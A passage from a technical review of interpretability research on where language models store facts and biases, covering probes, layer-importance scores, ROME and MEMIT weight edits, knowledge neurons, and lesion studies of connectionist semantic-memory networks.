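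Beniwal and Singh edited the weights of the selected layers to subtract the average difference between toxic and neutral activations. On PolyGuard, one of their two safety classifiers, editing MLP modules lowered the share of unsafe text by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B, while editing attention modules raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. They infer that MLP layers hold more direct toxic associations, while changes to attention may trigger refusals that PolyGuard penalises. Scores from the other classifier, Llama-Guard, improved after the attention edits. The printed PolyGuard instructions cover unsafe content and don't list refusal as a category, so the refusal explanation needs checking against the responses.

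These differences may also be not much larger than chance would produce. All the reported rates are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, as they would be if each came from 500 responses. For rates near 40%, the standard error of a difference between two independent samples of that size is about 3 points. The unedited Llama model has a rate of 37.8% in one comparison and 39.8% in another.

Each edit subtracts more from inputs whose activations are closer to the average toxic activation. Beniwal and Singh point out that a neutral input perpendicular to that average would pass through unchanged, but average toxic and neutral activations may be far from perpendicular. In the invented example with three neurons, the average neutral input would receive 72% of the full correction in layer 3 and 91% in layer 20. Such an edit can therefore damage ordinary text. Applying it at the highest strength to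 ten layers of Llama raised perplexity from 22 to 9,297, and measured toxicity fell to zero because the output was incoherent. The same settings in Gemma raised measured toxicity by 21 points.

### Probes and Shapley values

A probe can use many activations together, so a further method is needed to divide the credit for its accuracy among them. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by adding components to the probe in a random order and recording how much each one improves the result. A component's value is its average improvement over many orders:

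φ(i) = average of [accuracy with i and the components before it − accuracy with only those before it]

A component can have a high Shapley value without being necessary, even for the probe. Suppose a probe scores 50% by guessing, 70% with either head A or head B alone, and 72% with both. Whichever head is added first raises the score by 20 points, and the other adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives each head a Shapley value of 11 points, half of the 22 points above chance. Yet removing either head lowers the score by only 2 points, because the other supplies nearly the same information.

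For the second part of *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza trained probes to tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences using the outputs of every attention head. The probes were about 73% accurate for GPT-2 small and 80% for Llama-3.2-1B. D'Souza estimated Shapley values for the heads from 200 random orders, then for the individual neurons in the most influential tenth of heads. Removing the top 20% or so of heads by Shapley value from the probe's input reduced its accuracy to chance, as did removing about 5% of the neurons.

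The signal the probe used was therefore concentrated in those neurons, but switching them off barely changed the language models' output. The share of StereoSet items on which the model preferred the stereotype fell from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 small and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama.

D'Souza attributes this to redundancy. If many neurons contribute to a stereotyped direction in the residual stream, the rest can still produce it when some are missing. A probe on GPT-2's token embeddings alone also reached 73%, so the signal may already be present there.

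The embedding result also suggests a simpler explanation. Embeddings represent the words of a sentence before any layer has processed them, so a probe that does as well on embeddings as on attention outputs may only have learned which words StereoSet's writers tended to use for stereotypes. For example, in "The Hispanic is usually ___", the stereotyped word is "dirty" and the anti-stereotyped one is "clean". A probe could often guess correctly by treating negative words as stereotypes. There would then be little reason to expect that switching off the neurons it relied on would change the model's preferences.

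### Cosine similarity as a measure of a layer's importance

Another common score ranks layers by how much they change the residual stream, without comparing two kinds of text. It uses the cosine of the angle between the vector x entering a layer and the vector y leaving it:

C = average over tokens of [1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)]

A layer that leaves the direction of the vector unchanged scores zero. Researchers use the score to decide which layers they can remove from a model to make it smaller, and to compare the importance of layers across tasks.

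Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proved that a layer with a low score can still be essential. For any dataset with distinct inputs and any score above zero, however small, they show how to construct a transformer that answers every item correctly but gets every item wrong when a layer with exactly that score is removed. Every other layer in the model scores higher.

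The proof relies on later layers amplifying a small change. Suppose a layer turns the vector (10, 0) into (10, 0.1). The angle hardly changes, so C is only 0.00005. But if a later layer produces "Seattle" whenever the second number is above 0.05, removing the earlier layer loses the answer. Other layers can get high scores by making large changes to numbers that don't affect the answer. The same objection applies to S, which counts a difference in full even if no later layer uses it.

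A constructed example doesn't show that trained models behave this way, so Hinostroza and colleagues also removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important. The strength of the correlation between the cosine score and the loss of accuracy was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo had a very low cosine score, but removing it reduced the model's accuracy by an average of 66%.

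They also report that cosine similarity gave the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the problem, because with 28 layers even a rank one place off counts as wrong, and random ranking would be wrong 96.4% of the time. By their stricter definition of a serious error, the figure was 53.6%.

Instead, they recommend measuring the accuracy lost when a layer is removed:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy with the layer − chance)

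If accuracy without the layer falls below chance, they count the numerator as zero. By this measure, which layers matter depends on the task, whereas the cosine score had made each layer's importance look similar across tasks. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but by only 1% on a programming one. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics dataset.

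The better measure takes more computing. Choosing which quarter of Llama-3-8B to remove took 4.6 hours on average, compared with 9 minutes for cosine similarity. The better measure is also a knockout, and Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can make another more or less important. Even a measured loss of accuracy therefore describes a layer only in combination with the rest of the model.

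### Controls for an activation score

The two sets of text should differ only in the property under study. Paired sentences such as those in ParaDetox are better than unrelated toxic and neutral prompts, but the pairs still differ in vocabulary. A third set could replace the offensive words with harmless ones that are equally rare or emotional. If a layer responded just as strongly to these, its score would not be specific to toxicity. A similar check for probes is to train one on the token embeddings, where its accuracy shows how well the words alone predict the label.

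Researchers should correct for the size of activations before comparing layers or comparing attention modules with MLP modules. Reasonable corrections can produce different rankings, so a ranking is more convincing if it holds under several of them. Researchers who use ratios should at least exclude denominators near zero. A standardised difference also handles negative activations correctly.

A comparison with random neurons shows whether the score selected anything useful. The random set should contain the same number of neurons from the same layers, with activations of similar size, because changing large activations does more damage. Pan and colleagues matched the number of neurons. For a claim about layers, the comparison should use random layers from the whole network.

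Researchers should not judge a component on the same data they used to choose it. The layer that scores best out of 32 on one set of scenarios does so partly by luck, so it will look better on those scenarios than on new ones. Raimondi and colleagues could have chosen the layer on half of their scenarios and measured the remaining bias on the other half. Testing a claim about stereotypes in general also requires a different dataset, with sentences by different writers.

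An intervention then has to change the output that the claim is about. Lowering a probe's accuracy isn't enough, as the StereoSet experiment showed. The change should also be specific. Chen and colleagues divide the change in probability for the fact under study by the change for an unrelated fact. This ratio is useful but can again become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. Reporting both changes avoids this problem. Measuring fluency can also show whether toxicity fell only because the model stopped writing coherent text.

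## Editing weights as a test of where knowledge is stored

Changing a layer's weights and seeing the model's answer change shows that the layer stored the fact only if the same change would have failed in other layers. Editing weights seems to test storage more directly than patching or activation scores do, because if one layer's weights store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, changing those weights should change the model's answer. Researchers have often reasoned in the opposite direction, concluding from a changed answer that the layer they edited stored the fact.

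### Deriving a rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues designed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test storage in a single MLP module. They treat the module's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that links keys to values. A key k is the list of neuron activations at the last subject token, and its value v is the output that W computes from them. (These keys and values are activations, whereas in the key-value account by Geva and others they are rows of weights.) If the columns of K are all the keys that the layer has learned, and the columns of V are the matching values, a perfect memory would satisfy

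W K = V

A layer may have too many pairs for an exact solution, so ROME assumes that training found the W with the smallest total squared error. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

To insert a new fact, the edited matrix Ŵ must give exactly the new value v\* for the new key k\*, while keeping the error on the old pairs as small as possible. The method of Lagrange multipliers, which handles minimisation under a constraint, adds one term to the equation:

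Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Here Λ is a column vector that we still have to find. Subtracting the previous equation removes V. With C = K Kᵀ, this leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k\*)ᵀ

The constraint Ŵ k\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The numerator is the gap between the output we want and the current one. The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

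Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. We want the key (1, 0) to give the value (0, 2) instead. The gap is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and the denominator is 1. The update has rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), so the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). It turns (1, 0) into (0, 2). The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1) because it is perpendicular to the edited key. But the key (1, 1) overlaps with the edited key, so its value changes from (1, 1) to (0, 3). If (1, 1) were the key for another building in Seattle, the edit might also change where the model places that building.

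In a real model, C directs the edit away from combinations of neurons that are heavily active on ordinary text. Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the edited key is (1, 1). The key (1, 0) then receives 20% of the change and (0, 1) receives 80%. If C were the identity, each would receive half.

Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. They calculate k\* by averaging the subject's key over texts with different random openings, so that the edit doesn't depend on one context. They use gradient descent to find v\*, a module output that makes the model likely to predict the new object. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".

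"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 CounterFact records. After editing, the new object was more probable than the old one for practically every edited prompt and for 96.4% of the rewordings. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the true object was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded on every edited prompt, but it reduced the score on neighbouring subjects to 40.4%. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text that credited him with the first vaccine but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy.

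Meng and colleagues also compared edits at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Generalisation peaked at the 18th layer, close to where the MLP traces peaked. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLP modules store facts.

### Spreading a change over several layers

ROME's constraint allows only one new pair at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng and colleagues extended the approach to thousands of facts with MEMIT. It minimises the combined squared error on old and new pairs, which gives the update

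Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁ K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the new keys, R contains the gaps between the desired and current outputs, and C₀ is the statistic for the old keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect them. Unlike ROME's update, this one is a compromise between preserving the old outputs and producing the new ones. In the 2 × 2 example with C₀ equal to the identity, the key (1, 0) would give (0.5, 1), halfway between its old value and the new one.

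MEMIT also divides the change among several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3–8. It first finds the change to the residual stream after layer 8, at the last subject token, that would produce the new answer. It then edits the layers from the bottom up. Layer 3 has to supply a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every edit worked exactly, each layer would supply an equal share. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each edit because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

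Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J by dividing the edits equally among six layers. The edited model gave the right answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of their rewordings, while its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited prompts and 0.9% on unrelated facts. The edits were divided equally to keep each weight change small, so the equal split is not evidence that GPT-J had originally stored its facts evenly across those six layers.

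### Comparing edits with traces, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit works best in the layer where causal tracing places the fact. They used ROME to replace the object in each of the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J with a false one, at nine of the 28 layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Their rewrite score expresses the gain in the false object's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

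rewrite score = [P(after) − P(before)] / [1 − P(before)]

The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

Facts with a stronger trace at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), although they should have been easier to edit if edits worked best where a fact was stored. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how well the choice of layer and the strength of the trace predicted the rewrite score.

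| Predictor | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points.

Scores in this comparison were close to the maximum in eight of the nine layers, so much of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues' other experiments partly address this weakness, because the conclusion held when they measured success on rewordings or neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a second dataset or a method that sets representations to zero.

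They also varied the editing task to try to bring it closer to tracing. The table uses their prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Task | Subject's embedding | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Clean | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Restore the answer that the model gives to the noisy prompt |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less probable |
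| Fact Amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more probable |

They ran these tasks with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, which left much more unexplained than in the first test, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

The positive relation was clearest in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with at most 1.5 elsewhere. Fact Forcing is the only task that uses the same noisy input as tracing, and Hase and colleagues think this explains the relation. Even in this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from each fact's trace. Tracing hardly helped with Fact Erasure, which is closer to what a developer might want.

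These results don't contradict the match between editing and tracing that Meng and colleagues found, because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. If the middle layers were a good place to edit any fact, average edit success and average tracing effects could both peak there, even if an individual fact's trace didn't predict how well its own edit worked. The difference between averages and individual facts also helps explain why tracing and editing were closely correlated across layers in the diffusion model LLaDA. A developer can use an average trace to choose a range of layers to try, then compare those layers by editing them.

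Work from 2025 and 2026 on removing toxic and harmful output has had mixed results. Das and others found that using tracing to choose where to delete worked little better than picking low layers at random. Orgad and others selected individual weights that were effective targets, but these were spread over much of the network.

### Why a successful edit does not reveal the original location

The derivation of ROME shows why an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. The old values, V, disappear from the equations, so the edited matrix gives v\* for the key k\* even if W started as random numbers. The gradient search has already chosen v\* so that the later layers will turn it into the desired answer. The edit therefore depends on the layer having a usable key for the subject and a way for its output to affect the prediction.

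Suppose, using invented numbers, that layer 8 raises the score of "Seattle" by 3 points and layer 15 contributes nothing about the city. Editing layer 15 to raise the score of "Paris" by 10 points will change the answer, even though the weights in layer 8 still raise the score of "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in GPT-J, where an edit to one layer can override information accumulated across five or ten others.

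A failed edit is just as ambiguous as a successful one. At the last layer, the output at "Needle" cannot reach the end of the prompt, so an edit there should fail whether or not the layer stores facts.

Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit in a suggested location does not show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the edit had to be made there, or whether another location would have worked better. Testing these requires edits in other locations. Even the best layer for editing may not be where the knowledge is stored, since it may only have the cleanest keys or the easiest route to the output.

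### Knowledge neurons and grammar

The knowledge neuron thesis is a stronger claim than ROME's. According to Dai and others, a fact depends on only a few knowledge neurons, usually two to five. As evidence, they showed that suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, asked whether the same evidence would appear for something that nobody would call a fact.

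They ran the search on grammatical agreement in BERT, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "those horses" and the ungrammatical "that horses". One neuron in layer 9 appeared in the results for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". Another in layer 10 appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". The results were about as concentrated as those for facts, and the neurons were in the same upper layers.

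Suppressing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less probable. It had the same effect on "several" and "multiple", which were not used to find the neuron, so the neuron appears to have a general role. But it also made "scattered" less probable, even though that word doesn't require a plural noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

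The edits also had a small effect on the model's choices. Suppressing the selected neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the grammatical predictions. For facts, the paper cites tests by Yao and others in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Meng and colleagues got a similar result when they tested GPT-2 XL on CounterFact. After such an edit, the new object was more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% in the unedited model.

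Niu and colleagues then gave ROME two harder tests, one for symmetry and one for synonyms. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, a model with consistent knowledge should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that makes a lawyer the person who treats toothache, it should also say that a lawyer treats tooth pain. In their examples, GPT-2 XL still placed Rome in Italy and still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. ROME succeeded on 96–100% of the edited prompts in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, but it scored much lower on symmetry and synonyms. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP modules store "token expression patterns", which they don't consider knowledge.

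This is a good argument against calling a successful edit a change of belief, but a weaker one about where knowledge is stored. Meng and colleagues had already reported that the two directions of a statement need separate edits, so we would expect an edit to change one and not the other if the model stores them separately. The synonym failure also follows from the algebra, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" produce different keys, and an edit to one changes the other only as far as their keys overlap. Both failures are compatible with MLP modules storing narrow associations between phrases.

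The agreement results are harder to reconcile with the thesis. If a search finds a few important neurons for grammar as easily as for facts, finding them for facts is no reason to think they are specialised for knowledge. Niu and colleagues conclude that researchers need to study whole circuits, including attention. They also disagree with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help to control it, because they think the understanding has so far been too narrow.

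### Different neurons for different wordings

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) accept that the thesis oversimplifies, but defend a revised version of it. They argue that neurons are still the most natural unit to study and make claims easier to check. They propose that a set of neurons belongs to a particular question rather than a fact, and call this query localisation.

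To test it, they found the knowledge neurons for several wordings of each fact and calculated a consistency score:

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

Suppose three wordings give the sets of neurons {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}. Only neuron 2 of the eight appears more than once, so the score is 1/8. The team selected neurons in three ways and used a fixed threshold for consistency. All three methods classed 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B.

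The exact percentages depend on the threshold, but the underlying scores were low throughout. In Llama-3-8B, even the facts classed as consistent had average scores of only 0.16–0.19. However, all three selection methods rely on gradients, so a shared weakness may explain some of the inconsistency.

The team then erased facts by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The first three scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

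| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | For one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | For one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | For all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Chosen for consistency | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For an inconsistent fact, erasing the neurons for one wording barely changed the answers to other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording worked better but more than doubled perplexity. The last row shows the team's own method, which scores a neuron higher if its average relevance across wordings is high and lower if its relevance varies. This method kept most of the benefit while raising perplexity far less.

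Chen and colleagues interpret the improvement as support for query localisation, but it could equally support a weaker form of the original thesis. Their method looks for neurons that are relevant to *many* wordings, and its success suggests that such neurons exist even for facts classed as inconsistent. The results for the original wording are a problem for both accounts, because a score of about one third means that the model often kept the answer even after losing the neurons selected for that exact question.

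The second part of their proposal is that attention selects which neurons to use. When they reduced the largest attention scores, the activations of the question's knowledge neurons fell, while those of other neurons hardly changed. This shows that these knowledge neurons depend on information from attention. It doesn't establish the team's claim that attention only selects neurons, because an attention module that supplied part of the fact itself could have the same effect on the neurons above it.

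### Bias edits as evidence about location

Cai and colleagues edited models to reduce gender bias using almost the same mathematics as MEMIT. They searched for a module output that would give "he" and "she" the average of their original probabilities while leaving other words unchanged. Editing the lower layers reduced the gap between the pronouns' probabilities in all five models they tested. They report an average reduction of 71.4%, although the 15 results in their table, from five models and three datasets, average about 59%.

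They offer their comparison of lower, middle and upper layers as proof of the tracing result. The table gives the average gap in that comparison, in percentage points, on a second dataset, WinoBias.

| Model | Unedited | Lower layers | Middle layers | Upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 19.9 | 9.1 | 12.9 | 28.1 |
| Llama-7B | 19.2 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 21.4 |
| Llama-13B | 19.2 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 29.2 |

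Editing the lower layers worked best, as the traces had suggested. But editing the middle layers, outside the traced site, also removed 35–44% of the gap. Edits to the upper layers increased the gap, so they did affect the output. The search for the unbiased vector took place at the highest edited layer, which had only one layer above it in every upper-layer test. That left little of the network to carry the correction, so the search may have found vectors that worked poorly in new sentences. A fairer comparison would end the upper range a few layers lower. ROME could still rewrite facts at layer 25 of GPT-J, which has three layers above it.

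Even a perfect edit would not show where the bias came from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the embedding of "nurse" favours "she" by 2 points and an edited module in layer 8 now favours "he" by 2 points. The two pronouns would then score equally, but the edit would have offset the bias in the embedding without removing it. The tracing result and the success of the edit in the lower layers would both fit this explanation.

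A second method shows that a successful edit can be weak evidence of where bias is stored. In *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) traced biased statements by swapping one subject for another, such as a doctor for a nurse. The most influential layer was the first in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Llama-2, but the last in BERT and GPT-2 XL. At that layer they added a small trained network, called a Fairness Stamp, to correct the existing MLP module's output. The table shows each model's stereotype score on the gender items in StereoSet, where 50 is ideal.

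| Model | Layer chosen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Last | 60.3 | 51.2 |
| GPT-2 | First | 62.7 | 54.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | Last | 68.7 | 60.5 |
| GPT-Neo | First | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 | First | 66.3 | 55.7 |

The method reduced bias at both ends of the network. The layer chosen for GPT-2 XL also conflicts with Cai and colleagues' traces, which put the main MLP site for gender bias near the bottom, though the two teams used different prompts and kinds of corruption. The paper describes restoring activations at the subject's tokens, but in a GPT-type model, changing those activations in the last layer can't affect the prediction unless the subject ends the prompt. The trace for GPT-2 XL therefore needs another explanation.

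The Fairness Stamp can still work in the last layer because it acts on every token, including the final one, from which the model predicts the next word. A correction there can change the model's preference no matter which layer produced it. The stamp also affected some answers unrelated to bias. With it, Llama-2 kept its original answer on 79% of a set of ordinary facts about the groups concerned, such as which religion celebrates Easter.

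## What neural network models of semantic memory imply about location

Long before anyone edited GPT-2 XL, cognitive scientists were lesioning neural network models of semantic memory, our general knowledge of concepts and facts. They disabled some of a network's units or connections to learn how the brain might organise knowledge. These networks are tiny, but their builders often know what each unit represents, so they can check whether the location they infer from a lesion is correct.

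### Items, relations and attributes

Ross Quillian's 1960s theory of semantic memory gave each fact a definite place. It arranged concepts in a hierarchy, with "canary" below "bird" and "bird" below "animal", and attached "can sing" to "canary" but "can fly" to "bird". To work out whether a canary can fly, a person would look under "canary", find nothing about flying and move up to "bird".

In *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2008) present a theory in which semantic knowledge depends on the weights that connect many simple units, with no separate location for each fact. Learning adjusts those weights gradually. The theory builds on a network that David Rumelhart devised to learn the facts in Quillian's hierarchy.

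Rumelhart's network has an input unit for each item, such as a canary, a salmon or an oak, and one for each of four relations (ISA, IS, CAN and HAS). The output units stand for attributes. When the units for "canary" and CAN are on, the network should turn on "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Hidden units sit between the input and output units, and the builder doesn't specify their activations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on its connections, adds up the results, and passes the total through a nonlinear function.

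The weights start out small and random. After each training example, every weight changes by

Δw = ε × δ × a

where a is the activation of the sending unit, δ measures how much more input to the receiving unit would reduce the error, and ε is a small constant. Items with similar attributes come to produce similar patterns over the hidden units. Each pattern is a distributed representation, in which every unit takes part in representing many items. A canary has its own input unit and its own connections from that unit, but after those connections all the items use the same weights. No part of the network corresponds to Quillian's "can fly" under "bird".

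### New learning and gradual damage

Sharing weights has good and bad effects, which we can see in a network with two hidden units and one output for "can fly". Suppose a robin produces the hidden pattern (0.8, 0.6), a penguin produces (1, 0), and the output is the sum of each activation times its weight. The correct outputs are 1 for the robin and 0 for the penguin.

| Training | Weights | Output for robin | Output for penguin |
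|---|---|---|---|
| Robin only | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Then penguin only | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Robin and penguin in alternation | (0, 1.67) | 1 | 0 |

After the network learns about robins, it generalises to penguins, which is wrong for penguins but useful for most birds. Correcting the penguin error then damages what the network had learned about robins. The last row shows that the network can store both facts if training continues on both.

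Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe this interference can be. They trained a network on one set of addition problems and then on another, and it soon lost the ability to solve the first. McClelland (1994), in *L'organisation de la mémoire*, argues that the brain should therefore not store unique, arbitrary associations all at once in the system it uses for semantic knowledge. He proposes that the hippocampus learns new things quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly. Weight edits insert associations all at once, so the loss of unrelated facts in GPT-J after thousands of successive ROME edits may be a form of the same problem.

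Damage to shared weights also tends to remove details before generalities. People with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys conceptual knowledge, show the same pattern. One patient named a picture of a swan correctly in September 1991, called it a bird six months later, and called it an animal a year after that. Another patient, drawing a swan from memory after a ten-second delay, gave it four legs.

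In a network like Rumelhart's, damage distorts the pattern for "canary". The distorted pattern is still close to the patterns for other birds, which all lead to "can fly", so that attribute survives. But "can sing" depends on the small difference between the patterns for "canary" and "robin", so it disappears early. An experimenter who saw only the loss of "can sing" might conclude that the damaged units had stored it, although they had helped to represent every bird.

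These behaviours don't prove that knowledge is distributed. *Structured models of semantic cognition* (2008), a commentary on Rogers and McClelland's theory, argues that models with explicit categories and hierarchies can account for many of the same phenomena. It also suggests that the two approaches describe cognition at different levels and may be compatible. If so, a system's correct answers and errors may not show which kind of storage it uses.

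### Losing living things without a store for living things

Some brain injuries seem to remove knowledge of whole categories. In 1984, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, JBR, who could identify 90% of non-living things in pictures but only 6% of living ones. Other patients had the opposite problem. One matched spoken words to pictures correctly for 86% of animals and 96% of flowers but only 63% of objects.

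Warrington and her colleagues suggested that we know living things mainly by how they look and non-living things mainly by what they are for. This would explain why patients who had lost their knowledge of living things also had trouble with gemstones and fabrics, which is harder to explain if the brain simply stores living and non-living things separately.

Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, tested the idea in two steps. First, they asked 42 students to underline parts of dictionary definitions. Half marked descriptions of appearance, and the other half marked descriptions of what a thing does or is for. Living things had an average of 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. Non-living things had 1.57 and 1.11, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. The results supported only half the hypothesis, because even non-living things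 had more visual descriptions than functional ones.

They then built a network with 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning, of which 60 were visual and 20 functional. Names and pictures had no direct connections, so the network could get from one to the other only through the meaning units. It learned ten living and ten non-living things, each represented by a random pattern. A living thing used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and a non-living thing used 9.4 and 6.7. On average, therefore, each visual unit helped represent 2.7 living things and 1.6 non-living ones.

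Farah and McClelland destroyed a random share of one kind of unit and tested whether the network could still match names with pictures. They counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19.

| Share of units destroyed | Visual damage: living | Visual damage: non-living | Functional damage: living | Functional damage: non-living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
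| 40% | 86% | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 100% | 73% |

Damaging visual units mainly impaired the network's performance on living things, and damaging functional units impaired it only on non-living things. The pattern persisted in four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units. The network had no separate stores for living and non-living things, though a doctor who saw only these scores could reasonably have inferred that it did.

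The damage inside the network was much less selective than the accuracy scores. Farah and McClelland also compared the pattern of activity across the meaning units with the correct pattern, on a scale where the undamaged network scores 1. With 99% of the functional units destroyed, the match was 0.40 for living things and 0.36 for non-living things, even though accuracy was 100% and 73% respectively. A badly damaged pattern can still lead to the right name if every other name fits worse.

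The network also accounted for a fact that had seemed to count against the hypothesis. Patients who lose knowledge of how living things look often lose some knowledge of what they do, too. One patient could identify only 58% of animals from descriptions that didn't mention their appearance. In the model, units need input from one another to reach their correct values. When a lesion destroys most of the units that represent a living thing, the few that encode its function get too little input, even though they are undamaged. In a language model, knocking out one module could likewise remove a fact by depriving another, intact module of the input it needs.

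Farah and McClelland also accounted for a patient whose knowledge of living things failed only when the questions were verbal. They damaged the network's connections between names and visual meaning. Again, the network needed no separate store for spoken knowledge of animals.

### Double dissociations

Neuropsychologists give particular weight to double dissociations, in which one kind of damage impairs task A more than task B and another kind does the reverse. A single dissociation is weaker evidence because task A might simply be harder, in which case we would expect any damage to affect it more. The results for living and non-living things are a double dissociation, even though the system has no separate stores for the two.

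Farah and McClelland built their model with separate visual and functional units, and they set how much each category used them. Lesioning the model therefore revealed a real specialisation, but it was by type of feature, whereas the symptoms suggested specialisation by category. Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen built a related model with separate regions for types of features but not for categories. Impairments of particular categories appeared after both widespread and localised damage, mainly because the categories differed in which features tended to occur together. A selective loss therefore doesn't prove that the damage was in one place.

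David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) examined a network that reads words through their meaning. He and Shallice had given concrete words, such as "chair", more features of meaning than abstract ones. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired abstract words more, while severe damage to the "clean-up" units, which pull a rough meaning towards a known one, impaired concrete words more, even though both kinds of word used both parts of the network. Plaut also found that lesions with the same site and severity had different effects, so the pattern in a single patient could be misleading.

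A selective deficit after damage shows that the damaged part matters more for one task than for another. This could be because of the features involved, the difficulty of the task or the order of processing, so the deficit alone doesn't establish that there is a dedicated store.

### From small networks to transformers

This argument is a reason to be careful about inferences about transformers, but it doesn't show that they store knowledge the way the small networks do. One difference is size. Farah and McClelland's network had 80 units for meaning, while the MLP modules of GPT-2 XL have 6,400 neurons per layer, or about 307,000 in total. Random patterns of positive and negative values overlap less when they involve more units. Their typical cosine similarity is about 1/√n for n units, or 0.11 for 80 units and 0.0125 for 6,400. A transformer thus has much more room to keep unrelated facts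 from interfering with one another, though the patterns for related subjects may still overlap.

Sparse activity can reduce the overlap further, because many neurons are inactive on any one prompt. But thousands may still be active, far more than one neuron per fact.

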